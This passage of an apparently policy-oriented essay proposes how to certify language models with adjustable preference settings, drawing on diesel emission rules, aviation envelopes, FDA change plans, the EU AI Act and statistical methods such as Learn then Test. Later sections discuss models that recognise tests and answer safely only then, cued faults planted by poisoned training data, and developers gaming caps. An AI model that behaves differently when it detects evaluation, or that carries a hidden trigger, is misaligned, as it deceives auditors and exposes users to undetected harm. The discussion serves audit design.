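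The limit applies to averages over at least 30 seconds, so it still permits short bursts of higher emissions. An engine running at constant power could emit 10 grams per horsepower-hour for five seconds and 1.5 for the next 25. Its average would be 2.9, within the limit. A regulator of language models would also have to choose how many answers to average over, and even a single recipe for a toxic gas may be unacceptable.

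Before the change, a control strategy generally did not count as a defeat device if the official test substantially covered the conditions in which it operated. The new control area covered most driving, so applying that exception there would have left few strategies that could count as defeat devices. EPA therefore excluded the control area from the exception. A certificate for a conditioned model would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, a developer could deliberately make the model worse at some settings and defend the change by pointing out that the model stayed under the cap.

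Approval requires less evidence than the breadth of the not-to-exceed limit suggests. The manufacturer has to submit data for the fixed tests, but for the not-to-exceed limit it submits a statement that the engine will comply in all normal use, with a description of the testing and analysis behind it. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) established a stronger, later check, in which manufacturers measure exhaust from trucks in use with portable equipment. According to DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing*, EPA selects engine families each year, and the trucks do their normal work for a day with their regular drivers. An engine that fails in use is subject to the same enforcement, including recalls, as one that fails the older standard.

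The limit doesn't apply above 5,500 feet. Manufacturers can also ask EPA to exclude operating points that an engine can't reach in a particular vehicle, or to restrict testing in a region that accounts for less than 5% of use. In the first few years, EPA could approve an engine with a minor deficiency for one model year at a time, but not if a major emission control had failed completely. The ban on defeat devices still applies outside the control area.

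### How the control area missed most of the driving

In 1999, EPA excluded low speeds and loads partly because it thought engines spent little time there and the resulting emissions were relatively insignificant. Data from trucks on the road later contradicted this. DieselNet reports that less than 10% of a typical dataset counted toward the limit, a figure that Automotive Fleet traces to EPA's notice. Low-load operation could account for more than half of a truck's nitrogen oxide emissions over a workday.

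The technology had changed since EPA drew the boundary. Newer trucks clean their exhaust with a catalyst that works poorly when cold, as it often is in stop-and-go traffic. The limit doesn't apply when the exhaust leaving the catalyst is below 250°C, so a truck could comply all day and still produce most of its pollution in conditions the limit doesn't cover.

The same could happen to a certificate for the chemistry assistant. Suppose a regulator certifies helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8 because few customers use weights outside that range. If a later version does most of its harm at 0.9, or customers start to prefer that setting, the certificate could remain accurate while protecting fewer people. The regulator therefore needs records of which settings customers use, and has to redraw the range when those settings change.

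From model year 2027, the replacement in eCFR's *Criteria pollutant emission standards* sorts road data into two bins, one for idling and very light loads and the other for heavier work. The limit on nitrogen oxides is 10 grams per hour in the first bin and 58 milligrams per horsepower-hour in the second, about 1.7 times the main laboratory limit of 35. Both limits rise by a stated amount in cool weather. At 15°C, for example, the second is 80 milligrams. The standards also add a laboratory cycle for low loads. Because light work now has its own limit, low emissions on the highway can't offset high emissions at idle.

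The old rules cover engines built before December 20, 2026, a few days from now, according to a copy of the regulation at J. J. Keller Compliance Network. In July, EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) proposed changing how long engines must meet the new standards and letting manufacturers of medium and heavy engines pay a penalty to sell engines that don't meet them. The proposal leaves the tailpipe limits themselves in place, as Meisenbach, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules*.

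### Calculating the cars between two tested cars

European carmakers sell one model with many combinations of tires, body parts and equipment, each of which can change its fuel use. Annex XXI of Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151 lets them group similar cars in an *interpolation family*. The cars in a family share features such as the engine and type of transmission. The manufacturer tests a high vehicle, H, which needs the most energy to complete the driving cycle, and a low vehicle, L, which needs the least. It then calculates the carbon dioxide emissions of any car between them:

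CO₂ = CO₂(L) + K × (CO₂(H) − CO₂(L)), where K = (E − E_L)/(E_H − E_L).

Here E is the energy the car needs for the cycle, and E_L and E_H are the energies the two tested cars need. If L emits 120 grams per kilometer and H emits 140, a car whose energy demand is a quarter of the way from L to H gets a value of 125.

The two tested cars must differ by at least 5 grams per kilometer and normally by no more than 30, with a lower maximum for efficient cars. For a wider range, the manufacturer has to test a third car between them. If its result is too far from the line, the manufacturer has to split the family at that car. The manufacturer can't use the family's results for a car with a different type of engine.

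The formula is for carbon dioxide and fuel use, which change gradually with the energy a car needs. It doesn't show that a car meets the limits on toxic pollutants. A regulator could likewise allow interpolation for the average length or formality of the chemistry assistant's answers, but not for how often the assistant gives dangerous advice.

The EU method and the diesel rule also use the interpolated figure differently. A European carmaker reports it as the car's result, while the diesel rule treats it as a ceiling that a measurement can show the engine has exceeded. The diesel approach is safer for language models, because the developer remains responsible if the behavior between two tested settings is worse than expected.

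### The flight envelope

An airliner has to be safe at many combinations of weight, balance, speed and load, and test pilots can't fly them all. Section 25.21 of the US airworthiness rules lets the manufacturer demonstrate compliance through tests, or through equally accurate calculations based on tests. If the manufacturer can't reasonably infer compliance from the combinations it has investigated, it must systematically investigate every probable combination of weight and balance.

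This makes the manufacturer responsible for justifying an inference. If the same rule applied to conditioned models, a developer who wanted credit for an untested setting would have to show why tests of nearby settings are informative. The experiments on merged and conditioned models don't yet provide a general reason, so the developer would have to test every setting on offer, which is feasible for eleven settings but impossible for a continuous range.

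The structural rules cover every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary of a stated envelope. They also add margins. The structure must generally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The maximum operating speed must be far enough below the design dive speed that pilots are very unlikely to exceed the dive speed by accident.

A developer could add a margin by offering helpfulness weights up to 0.8 and testing the model up to 0.9. This would help if harm increases toward the helpful end of the range, but not if the model gives false advice only between 0.32 and 0.38. As in the earlier three-output example, the developer would still need to test inside the range.

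The flight manual lists the aircraft's operating limits, and pilots have to follow them. A pilot who flies too fast breaks the rules but doesn't void the approval of the design. The manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if it changes the design so much that it has to show compliance almost from scratch. A company that hosts a conditioned model could enforce an approved range more strictly, by having its software reject any setting outside it. It couldn't do so once customers had downloaded the parameters.

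### Medical software that is allowed to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future versions of a medical device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again each time.

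In its guidance for software with AI, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify which images the company will use, how it will retrain the software, and how well the new version must perform before release. The device has to keep its intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to turn the product into a cancer detector.

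The FDA approves the plan before the later versions exist, inferring that any version made by the approved method that passes the approved tests will be acceptable. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if the ordinary rules would require one. A company that uses the plan but doesn't follow the protocol may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

This precedent suits a fixed set better than a conditioned model. A developer with six models could get approval for a plan to add a seventh, then train and test it before any customer used it. A customer who moves a conditioned model's helpfulness weight from 0.30 to 0.37 gets new behavior immediately, with no test in between. Such a plan would work for retraining a conditioned model, but its protocol would have to cover the whole range of settings every time.

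### Changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a similar provision. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must carry out a conformity assessment before release and repeat it after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

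Article 43 adds an explicit exemption for systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. A conditioned model's parameters stay the same when a customer changes the setting, so the exemption doesn't fit it exactly. But the general definition probably leads to the same result, because it would be hard to argue that a move from 0.2 to 0.6 was unforeseen if the provider included the full range of weights in the first assessment.

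For that first assessment, Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It doesn't specify how many settings in the range to test, or whether a threshold applies to the average result or the worst one. Under a loose reading, a provider could comply with one average over all settings. For many high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

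These rules probably wouldn't apply to the chemistry assistant. The Act's high-risk category for education covers uses such as admissions, grading and cheating detection, but not answering pupils' questions. If the underlying model is *general-purpose*, meaning it can perform a wide range of tasks, the company that trained it would have separate duties.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat a provider's further development of a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life cycle. Six assistants that one company fine-tunes from one base would therefore probably count as a single model, as would a conditioned model with infinitely many settings. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Changing a preference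 weight or a system prompt uses no training compute, so it falls below that threshold.

The compute threshold is a reasonable way to avoid treating every small customer as a developer, but it is a poor guide to behavior. Training GPT-4o on poisoned fish recipes took a tiny fraction of the compute used in its original training, but it was enough to plant a cued fault.

### Similarly safe models in the code of practice

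The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, offers a shortcut that resembles certification by family. A developer who has fully assessed one model can use it as a *safe reference model*. For a given systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons, a second model can count as similarly safe or safer on three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the second model to cause that harm;
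- the second model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or the like that could materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip some of the work for the second model, including the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. For a fixed set of models, this could reduce testing considerably. After fully assessing the assistant at a helpfulness weight of 0.4, for example, the developer could run only the lighter tests on the one at 0.2.

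Two of the three conditions are weak because they depend on what the developer foresees or knows. Benchmarks can't be relied on to catch what the developer misses, since the models trained on insecure code failed the standard test only when the cue was present. A developer who didn't know about the cue could honestly declare such a model similar to a clean one, at least for a risk that depends on misaligned answers.

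The code does not specify which setting of a conditioned model should produce the benchmark scores. A developer might compare the two models only at their default settings. A stricter comparison would use each model's worst setting, because a malicious user who can choose the setting will not choose the safest one.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Act as adopted set a start date of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

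### What the US bills would evaluate

No federal frontier AI law is in force, but members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. Representatives introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the bill's requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, which vary with the developer's size. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also describes audits and transparency reports for developers.

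These duties apply to a developer and its models. The list leaves open whether a new version needs its own audit, and whether an audit must cover the settings and system prompts that customers use. The ongoing assessments could catch a dangerous configuration after release if the evaluators know it exists.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes a revised FRONTIER Act that sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The approval would apply to the model as released, so how much it covers would depend on whether the regulator treats a later change of settings as a new release. Test cases would include a new version, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a new configuration, such as the instruction that set off Grok's antisemitic posts.

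The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators on site could ask for tests at unusual settings and see changes that never lead to a public release. Liability would cover harm under any configuration, so no one would have to decide in advance which configurations count. But it works only after someone has been hurt and has traced the injury to the model. Tracing would be difficult if the cause was bad ventilation advice given months earlier.

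### What engines have and language models lack

Speed and load largely describe a diesel engine's operating state, so an engineer can plot every moment of a journey on a chart of the two. Preference weights also give each setting coordinates, so a regulator can define a range of settings and choose test points inside it. Prompts have no such coordinates, so a regulator can't interpolate between two of them, such as a question about cleaning products and a remark about a fishing trip, or draw a control area around the prompts in normal use.

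Even for settings, the link between coordinate and behavior is weaker than it is for cars. The energy a car needs depends on its weight, air resistance and tires, and burning fuel to supply that energy produces carbon dioxide. A preference weight is only a number used in training. The scores Tsoi and Dönmez published for their fixed models give a rough idea of how well a straight line between the two neighboring models would predict the scores of a model between them. Higher cost means more harm.

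| Helpfulness weight | Cost predicted by the line | Directly trained model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 3.96 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 7.84 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 10.81 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 12.48 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

The line predicts well in the upper half of the range, but at 0.1 and 0.3 the directly trained models are 2.67 and 1.58 points more harmful than it predicts. The merged models never exceed the line by more than 0.41, so a rule based on interpolation suits a merged family better, at least for average cost. None of these models is conditioned, and a conditioned model could be smoother or rougher.

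Pollution is also much easier to measure than harm. An engine emits some nitrogen oxides whenever it burns fuel, so an eight-hour shift provides 960 half-minute readings. If the chemistry assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, there is a 38% chance that 960 answers include none. Someone also has to recognize the dangerous answer, whereas an exhaust analyzer gives the same kind of reading in every truck.

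Physics did not protect regulators from engine software, though, because an engine computer can change its behavior abruptly when it detects certain conditions. EPA responded partly by asking manufacturers to disclose such controls. This works because an engineer wrote each control and can describe it, but a language model can respond to a cue that no one at its developer wrote. In the recipe experiment, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer whose training data contained bad examples by accident would not know there was anything to disclose.

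## How a certificate for a conditioned model could be built

An auditor can test a conditioned model by drawing prompts at random from a defined group and running them at a short list of settings, since prompts can't be plotted on a chart the way engineers plot speed and load. A certificate based on such tests would cover a *behavior envelope*, a stated range of settings and conditions within which a system stays inside stated limits. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) listed problems that still needed technical work, including how to certify the uses in which an AI system works well. Existing statistical methods can solve part of that problem for a conditioned model.

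### The parts of an envelope

An envelope for the chemistry assistant could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted settings | Helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Prompt population | Questions that schools and cleaning firms sent in the past three months |
| Harms measured | Advice that could injure someone; false statements about safety |
| Limit for each harm | 1% of answers for dangerous advice, 2% for false statements |
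| Confidence level | 95% for all approved settings together |
| Events that require a new test | Retraining, a new system prompt, a newly listed harm, or a marked change in what customers ask |

A limit of 1% is far too high for advice about toxic gas, but it keeps the numbers in the example small.

Leaving out any part of the certificate makes it easier to pass off a weak result as a strong one. A developer who doesn't have to name the prompt population can test on easy questions, and one who doesn't have to state a confidence level can report a harm rate of zero after 20 prompts. The certificate also has to identify the parameters, system prompt and filters.

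### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a method for models with an adjustable control, such as the threshold at which an image classifier reports an object. It tests a finite list of settings and returns the ones that meet a limit on risk. For the chemistry assistant, it would work as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor lists N settings and chooses a limit α on the harm rate and a permitted chance of error δ.
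2. For each setting, the auditor starts by assuming that the harm rate is above α.
3. The auditor sends n prompts at each setting and counts the harmful answers, k. The p-value is the chance of getting k or fewer harmful answers if the true rate were exactly α.
4. The auditor approves every setting whose p-value is at most δ/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting then has a harm rate of α or less. Dividing δ by N is the Bonferroni correction again. It doesn't require the results at different settings to be independent, so the auditor can use the same prompts at all of them. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, the method also doesn't assume that harm rises steadily with the weight.

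The counts in this example are invented. The auditor sends 2,000 prompts at each of five weights, with a limit of 1% and a permitted error of 5%. Each weight therefore needs a p-value of 0.01 or less.

| Helpfulness weight | Harmful answers | Observed rate | p-value | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 16 | 0.80% | 0.22 | No |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.35% | 0.0007 | Yes |
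| 0.7 | 11 | 0.55% | 0.021 | No |
| 0.9 | 25 | 1.25% | 0.89 | No |

Four of the five observed rates are below 1%, but the auditor can approve only two settings. At a weight of 0.7, a true rate of 1% would produce 11 or fewer harmful answers 2.1% of the time, which is too often when the auditor has five chances to be wrong. The setting may still be safe enough, and testing more prompts might have shown that. With 2,000 prompts, a setting with a true harm rate of 0.5% passes about 46% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2% passes 99% of the time.

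The auditor can sometimes approve more settings by checking them in an order chosen in advance. In *fixed-sequence testing*, each setting needs a p-value of only 0.05, but the auditor must stop at the first failure. An auditor who went from the most cautious weight to the most helpful would approve only 0.1 before stopping at 0.3, which is fewer settings than before. If a separate pilot test had suggested trouble at 0.3, the auditor could have chosen the order 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and approved three settings. Choosing that order after seeing the counts in the table would void the guarantee.

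To cover several harms, the auditor calculates a p-value for each harm and uses the largest one at each setting. If the weight of 0.5 had a p-value of 0.03 for false statements, it would fail despite its good result on dangerous advice. The auditor doesn't have to divide δ again by the number of harms, because a setting has to pass on all of them.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) stress in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that this kind of guarantee doesn't mean that failures never occur or that a system performs equally well under all conditions. If 1 prompt in 500 asks about a particular pair of products, and the assistant always gives a dangerous answer to it, that adds only 0.2 percentage points to the harm rate, so the setting could easily pass.

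### Extensions to language models

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe newer versions of the method, including one that selects prompts for a language model. Two other versions would make audits of conditioned models more practical.

An auditor using the basic method can't look at the result for 0.3, add another 1,000 prompts and test again, because repeated checks raise the chance of passing by luck. Adaptive versions allow this by treating the test as a series of bets. For example, the auditor could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.005 after every harmless answer and by 0.505 after every harmful one. At a true harm rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An auditor with five settings can therefore approve any setting whose stake reaches 100, whenever that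 happens. A run of 924 harmless answers from the start would be enough, and a setting with a harm rate of 0.2% would typically need about 1,300 answers.

The other version reduces the number of answers people have to read. An AI judge rates a large sample, and human reviewers check a smaller one to correct the judge's errors. If the judge marks 0.6% of 20,000 answers as harmful, and reviewers checking 2,000 answers find a harm rate 0.2 percentage points higher than the judge did, the corrected estimate is 0.8%. The auditor must still allow for uncertainty in the correction, which can be large when harm is rare.

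*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a related method to combine two fixed models, a helpful one called the Primary and a cautious one called the Guardian. The Primary scores possible answers, and the system keeps those that score within a margin λ of the best. If only one answer is left, the system uses it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among the remaining answers. A larger margin gives the Guardian more influence, so λ works like a preference setting.

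A few hundred examples are enough to set the margin. With 400 examples and a limit of 0.05 on the average loss, the developer picks the smallest margin whose average loss on the examples is at most about 0.048. The loss is the gap between the Guardian's score for the best answer on the whole list and its score for the best answer the Primary let through. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the Guardian's scores. If the Guardian rates any mixture as safe when a window is open, the system can advise opening a window without any loss. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance of approving a bad setting.

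### Which settings go on the list

Learn then Test needs a finite list of settings, but many controls are continuous. *DIAL* (2026) presents a numerical dial for how closely a language model follows an instruction. At level 1, the model is trained to behave as if the instruction were in its prompt. Lower levels weaken the instruction's effect and higher levels strengthen it. The paper suggests that parents could set the level for an instruction such as "Keep it child-safe", and companies could set it for product policies.

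Training covers levels from 0.5 to 2, and the behavior can vary enormously over that range. The dial imitates a formula that combines the probabilities of each next word with and without the instruction:

p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α.

If a word that begins a harmful answer has a probability of 40% without the instruction and 1% with it, the formula gives it 7.6% at level 0.5 and 0.015% at level 2. A certificate would have to limit the dial to a few listed levels, and the auditor would have to test those levels separately for each instruction.

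In *DIAL*'s tests, models expressed a requested concept more strongly as the level rose, which would give an auditor a natural order for fixed-sequence testing. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which studied activation steering for 50 behaviors, found that a trait grew stronger and then weaker as the steering strength increased. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), developers currently choose the strength by ad hoc tuning, so the settings they offer may be a poor guide to which settings need testing.

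### Rounding requests to approved settings

Once the auditor has a list of approved settings, the company's software can round every request to one of them. The guarantee is no weaker after rounding, because it covers all the approved settings at once. In the example, where only 0.1 and 0.5 passed, a customer who asks for 0.2 gets 0.1, and one who asks for 0.9 gets 0.5.

This makes the model somewhat less steerable. If customers' requests were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding to 0.1 or 0.5 would move them by 0.17 on average. Customers at the helpful end would be affected most, since a request for 1 would get 0.5. The average move would fall to 0.05 with all five weights approved, and to 0.025 with eleven weights in steps of 0.1. Even a small move can noticeably change the harm score, as Tsoi and Dönmez found with fixed models.

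Different customers may also choose different weights. If most schools use 0.1 and most cleaning firms use 0.5, the auditor should test each weight on questions from the customers who will use it. A test on a mixture of both groups' questions could hide a high harm rate for cleaning firms at 0.5.

The lock has to cover every way of setting the control. If the model takes its preference weights from the prompt, a user may be able to type different weights into an ordinary message, and the software may not recognize every way of writing them. A control that mixes adapters is easier to lock because the user's text doesn't set the mixture.

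### Separating the limit from the test

Learn then Test can check whether a model meets a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then runs an agreed statistical test to show that the system's failure rate is below the limit. Levy and Perl argue that the choice of limit is a value judgment that engineers shouldn't make on their own, and that publishing it would let others repeat the test and challenge the result.

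The proposed test makes small random changes to an input and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these confidence values to estimate how often such changes would cause an error. It then averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin using Hoeffding's inequality.

Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognize pedestrians in camera images. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example shows how certification would proceed but includes no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

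This test could not verify a limit that low. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. The test also measures failures per image, so someone would have to convert the result to failures per hour. If a regulator applied aviation's limit to a system that auditors can only sample, no developer could show that their system met it.

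The test doesn't suit language models well either. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence readings often didn't follow a normal curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate, and the two that Levy and Perl quote were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. Learn then Test doesn't require the readings to follow a normal curve, so it could replace their test in the second stage.

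Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the system or its use changes materially. They cite research in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The prompt population should therefore include ordinary variations in wording and layout.

### Certificates and benchmark scores

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue for certificates modeled on control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and power grids. They note that a benchmark measures typical behavior on a fixed test set, which developers can overfit or game. A certificate states how confident the auditor is and under what conditions the guarantee can fail. They think regulators could adopt such guarantees before researchers solve the harder problems, and could eventually extend them from single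 features to whole systems.

They also write that such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". That is too strong for certificates based on sampling. The sampling theorem from *GenCtrl*, one of their own examples, holds only for the input distribution the analyst chose. Learn then Test has the same limitation, so a developer could game it by choosing an easy prompt population. The advantage over a benchmark is that the envelope has to describe that population, so others can object to the choice.

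*Controllable AI* also describes a way to correct a model while it runs. A simple sensor reads a feature, such as toxicity, from the activations in each layer. If the reading is outside a permitted band, a controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced negative language while keeping the text about as natural as before. A controller like this might help with a conditioned model that accepts a continuous range of weights, because it could run at every weight. But it keeps only the sensor's reading inside the band, so an answer can still be harmful if the sensor misses what makes it harmful.

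### When customers write their own settings

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for a locked model. Instead of a weight, an authorized customer submits a *safety configuration*, a written description of what the model may and may not produce. A game company, for example, might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The provider reviews the configuration, changes it if necessary and adds it to the system prompt. The customer's users get an interface with the configuration already in place and never have direct access to the underlying model.

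Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow such configurations. They generated several answers to each prompt, penalized forbidden content more heavily than unanswered requests, and trained the model to prefer the better answers. They then tested it on 3,200 prompts under eight configurations, three of which involved kinds of content left out of training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the last row, the trained model also checks its own answers and replaces those it judges unsafe with refusals.

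| Version | Helpful and allowed, familiar configurations | Helpful but forbidden, familiar | Helpful and allowed, new configurations | Helpful but forbidden, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained on configurations | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Trained, with self-check | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training made the model much more useful, but the model also gave forbidden answers more often. Zhang and colleagues' main score adds credit for helpful, allowed answers and subtracts it for helpful, forbidden ones. It nearly doubled, from 0.217 to 0.408, because the gain from allowed answers outweighed the loss from forbidden ones. An envelope with a separate limit for each harm wouldn't let helpfulness offset forbidden answers. With a 5% limit on forbidden answers, the untrained model would be under the limit on this test and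 the trained one over it. The prompts were deliberately risky, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

The provider has reason to test each new configuration as well as read it, because results were weaker on new configurations. Zhang and colleagues also wrote five realistic configurations with 40 prompts each, and human raters found helpful but forbidden answers to 8% of the 200 prompts. Testing a configuration takes many prompts, because even one that produced no forbidden answers to its 40 prompts could have a true rate as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence.

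Some companies now have similar access rules. Anthropic's life sciences program and OpenAI's Daybreak give approved users looser safeguards, but the companies decide which options exist. Research such as *DIAL* has produced finer controls. A provider that combined approved access with finer controls would still need to measure the harm rate at each approved setting.

### What each arrangement costs to certify

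A *locked* conditioned model accepts only listed settings, and an *open* one accepts any weight. The table compares both with sets of fixed-preference models. It assumes that the auditor approves settings one by one, allows no harmful answers in the test, and requires 95% confidence that at most 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful.

| Arrangement | Prompts for the first certificate | What it covers | Prompts after repairing one setting |
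|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model, 11 settings | 59,301 | Every available setting | 59,301 |
| Fixed set of 11 models | 59,301 | Every model | 5,391 |
| Fixed set of 6 models | 28,716 | Every model | 4,786 |
| Open model | 2,995 | Only the average over random settings | 2,995 |

The open model is the easiest to certify because its certificate covers so little. Certifying a limit on harm at its worst setting would also require a known bound on how fast the harm rate changes between weights.

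The locked conditioned model and the set of eleven fixed models get equally strong certificates with the same amount of initial testing. Retraining the conditioned model can change its behavior at all eleven settings, so each repair requires 53,910 more test prompts than it would in the fixed set. But a conditioned model takes much less computing to train, so a developer who rarely updates the model may prefer to lock one. A fixed set may save money if individual settings often need repair.

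### Attackers and changing customers

A harm rate of 1% on ordinary prompts doesn't limit an attacker, who can keep trying until a prompt works. Levy and Perl explicitly leave deliberate attacks out of their certificate. An auditor could add a second population of prompts, generated by a particular attack program, with its own limit on how often the attack succeeds at each setting. That would cover the tested program, but not a better one developed later.

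An attacker can exploit the choice of settings too. If each of eleven approved settings gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and those prompts don't overlap, someone who tries a random prompt at all eleven has an 11% chance of getting a harmful answer. A company can prevent this by assigning each account one setting and reviewing requests to change it. A set of fixed-preference models has the same weakness if every user can choose any model.

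A certified system can also exceed its limit without any change to the model if ordinary customers start asking a different mix of questions. In this invented case, the assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about mixing products and 0.2% of all others. If 5% of questions are about mixing, the overall harm rate is 0.69%, which is within the 1% limit. If that share rises to 10%, the harm rate rises to 1.18%.

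A separate limit for each kind of question would solve this, because if each kind has a harm rate below 1%, any mixture does too. But two kinds of question at five settings require ten tests, and ten kinds require fifty. An option that needs fewer tests is to monitor the mix of questions and require a new test when it moves outside a stated range. An expiry date would help catch changes that the monitoring misses.

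### Harms nobody listed

A certificate can't cover a harm that nobody thought to measure. But if the auditor keeps all the test answers, reviewers can score them for a newly identified harm without running the model again. If someone discovered the harm from those answers, however, the auditor needs a fresh sample for a valid p-value.

Keeping the answers doesn't help if none of the test prompts triggered the harm. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general limit of this kind. They take a sound model and make a copy that also responds strongly to an input feature absent from the certification data. The two models give identical answers on that data, so any test based only on the answers will flag the copy exactly as often as the sound model. The copy can then make errors once the feature appears in real use.

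A model trained on poisoned fish recipes could pass Learn then Test in the same way if none of the test prompts mentioned fishing. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification against such faults needs evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. If a provider won't release the parameters, they suggest, for example, a third-party audit or a secure environment where an auditor can examine them.

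Access to the parameters is necessary under the theorem's conditions but may not be enough. In the proof, the altered copy differs from the sound model by one extra weight on one feature. In a language model with billions of parameters, an auditor might not recognize the change, especially without a trusted reference model. More varied prompts would also help, because the theorem no longer applies once the test includes the cue.

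### Models that recognize tests

Learn then Test assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of real prompts, but recognizes 90% of test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. With 2,000 test prompts and a 1% limit, the auditor will measure a harm rate of about 0.2% and approve the setting 99% of the time. More prompts of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

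The auditor can make tests harder to recognize by reusing real customers' prompts, with permission, and sending them through the ordinary service. After release, reviewers can check a sample of real answers against the test results. In the example, 2,000 real answers would contain about 40 harmful ones, compared with about 4 in the test.

An open conditioned model could learn to treat unusual weights as a sign of an audit. For example, an auditor might check a weight of 0.37 that no customer ever uses. With a locked model, auditors and customers use the same few settings, so the weight doesn't reveal whether the model is being tested.
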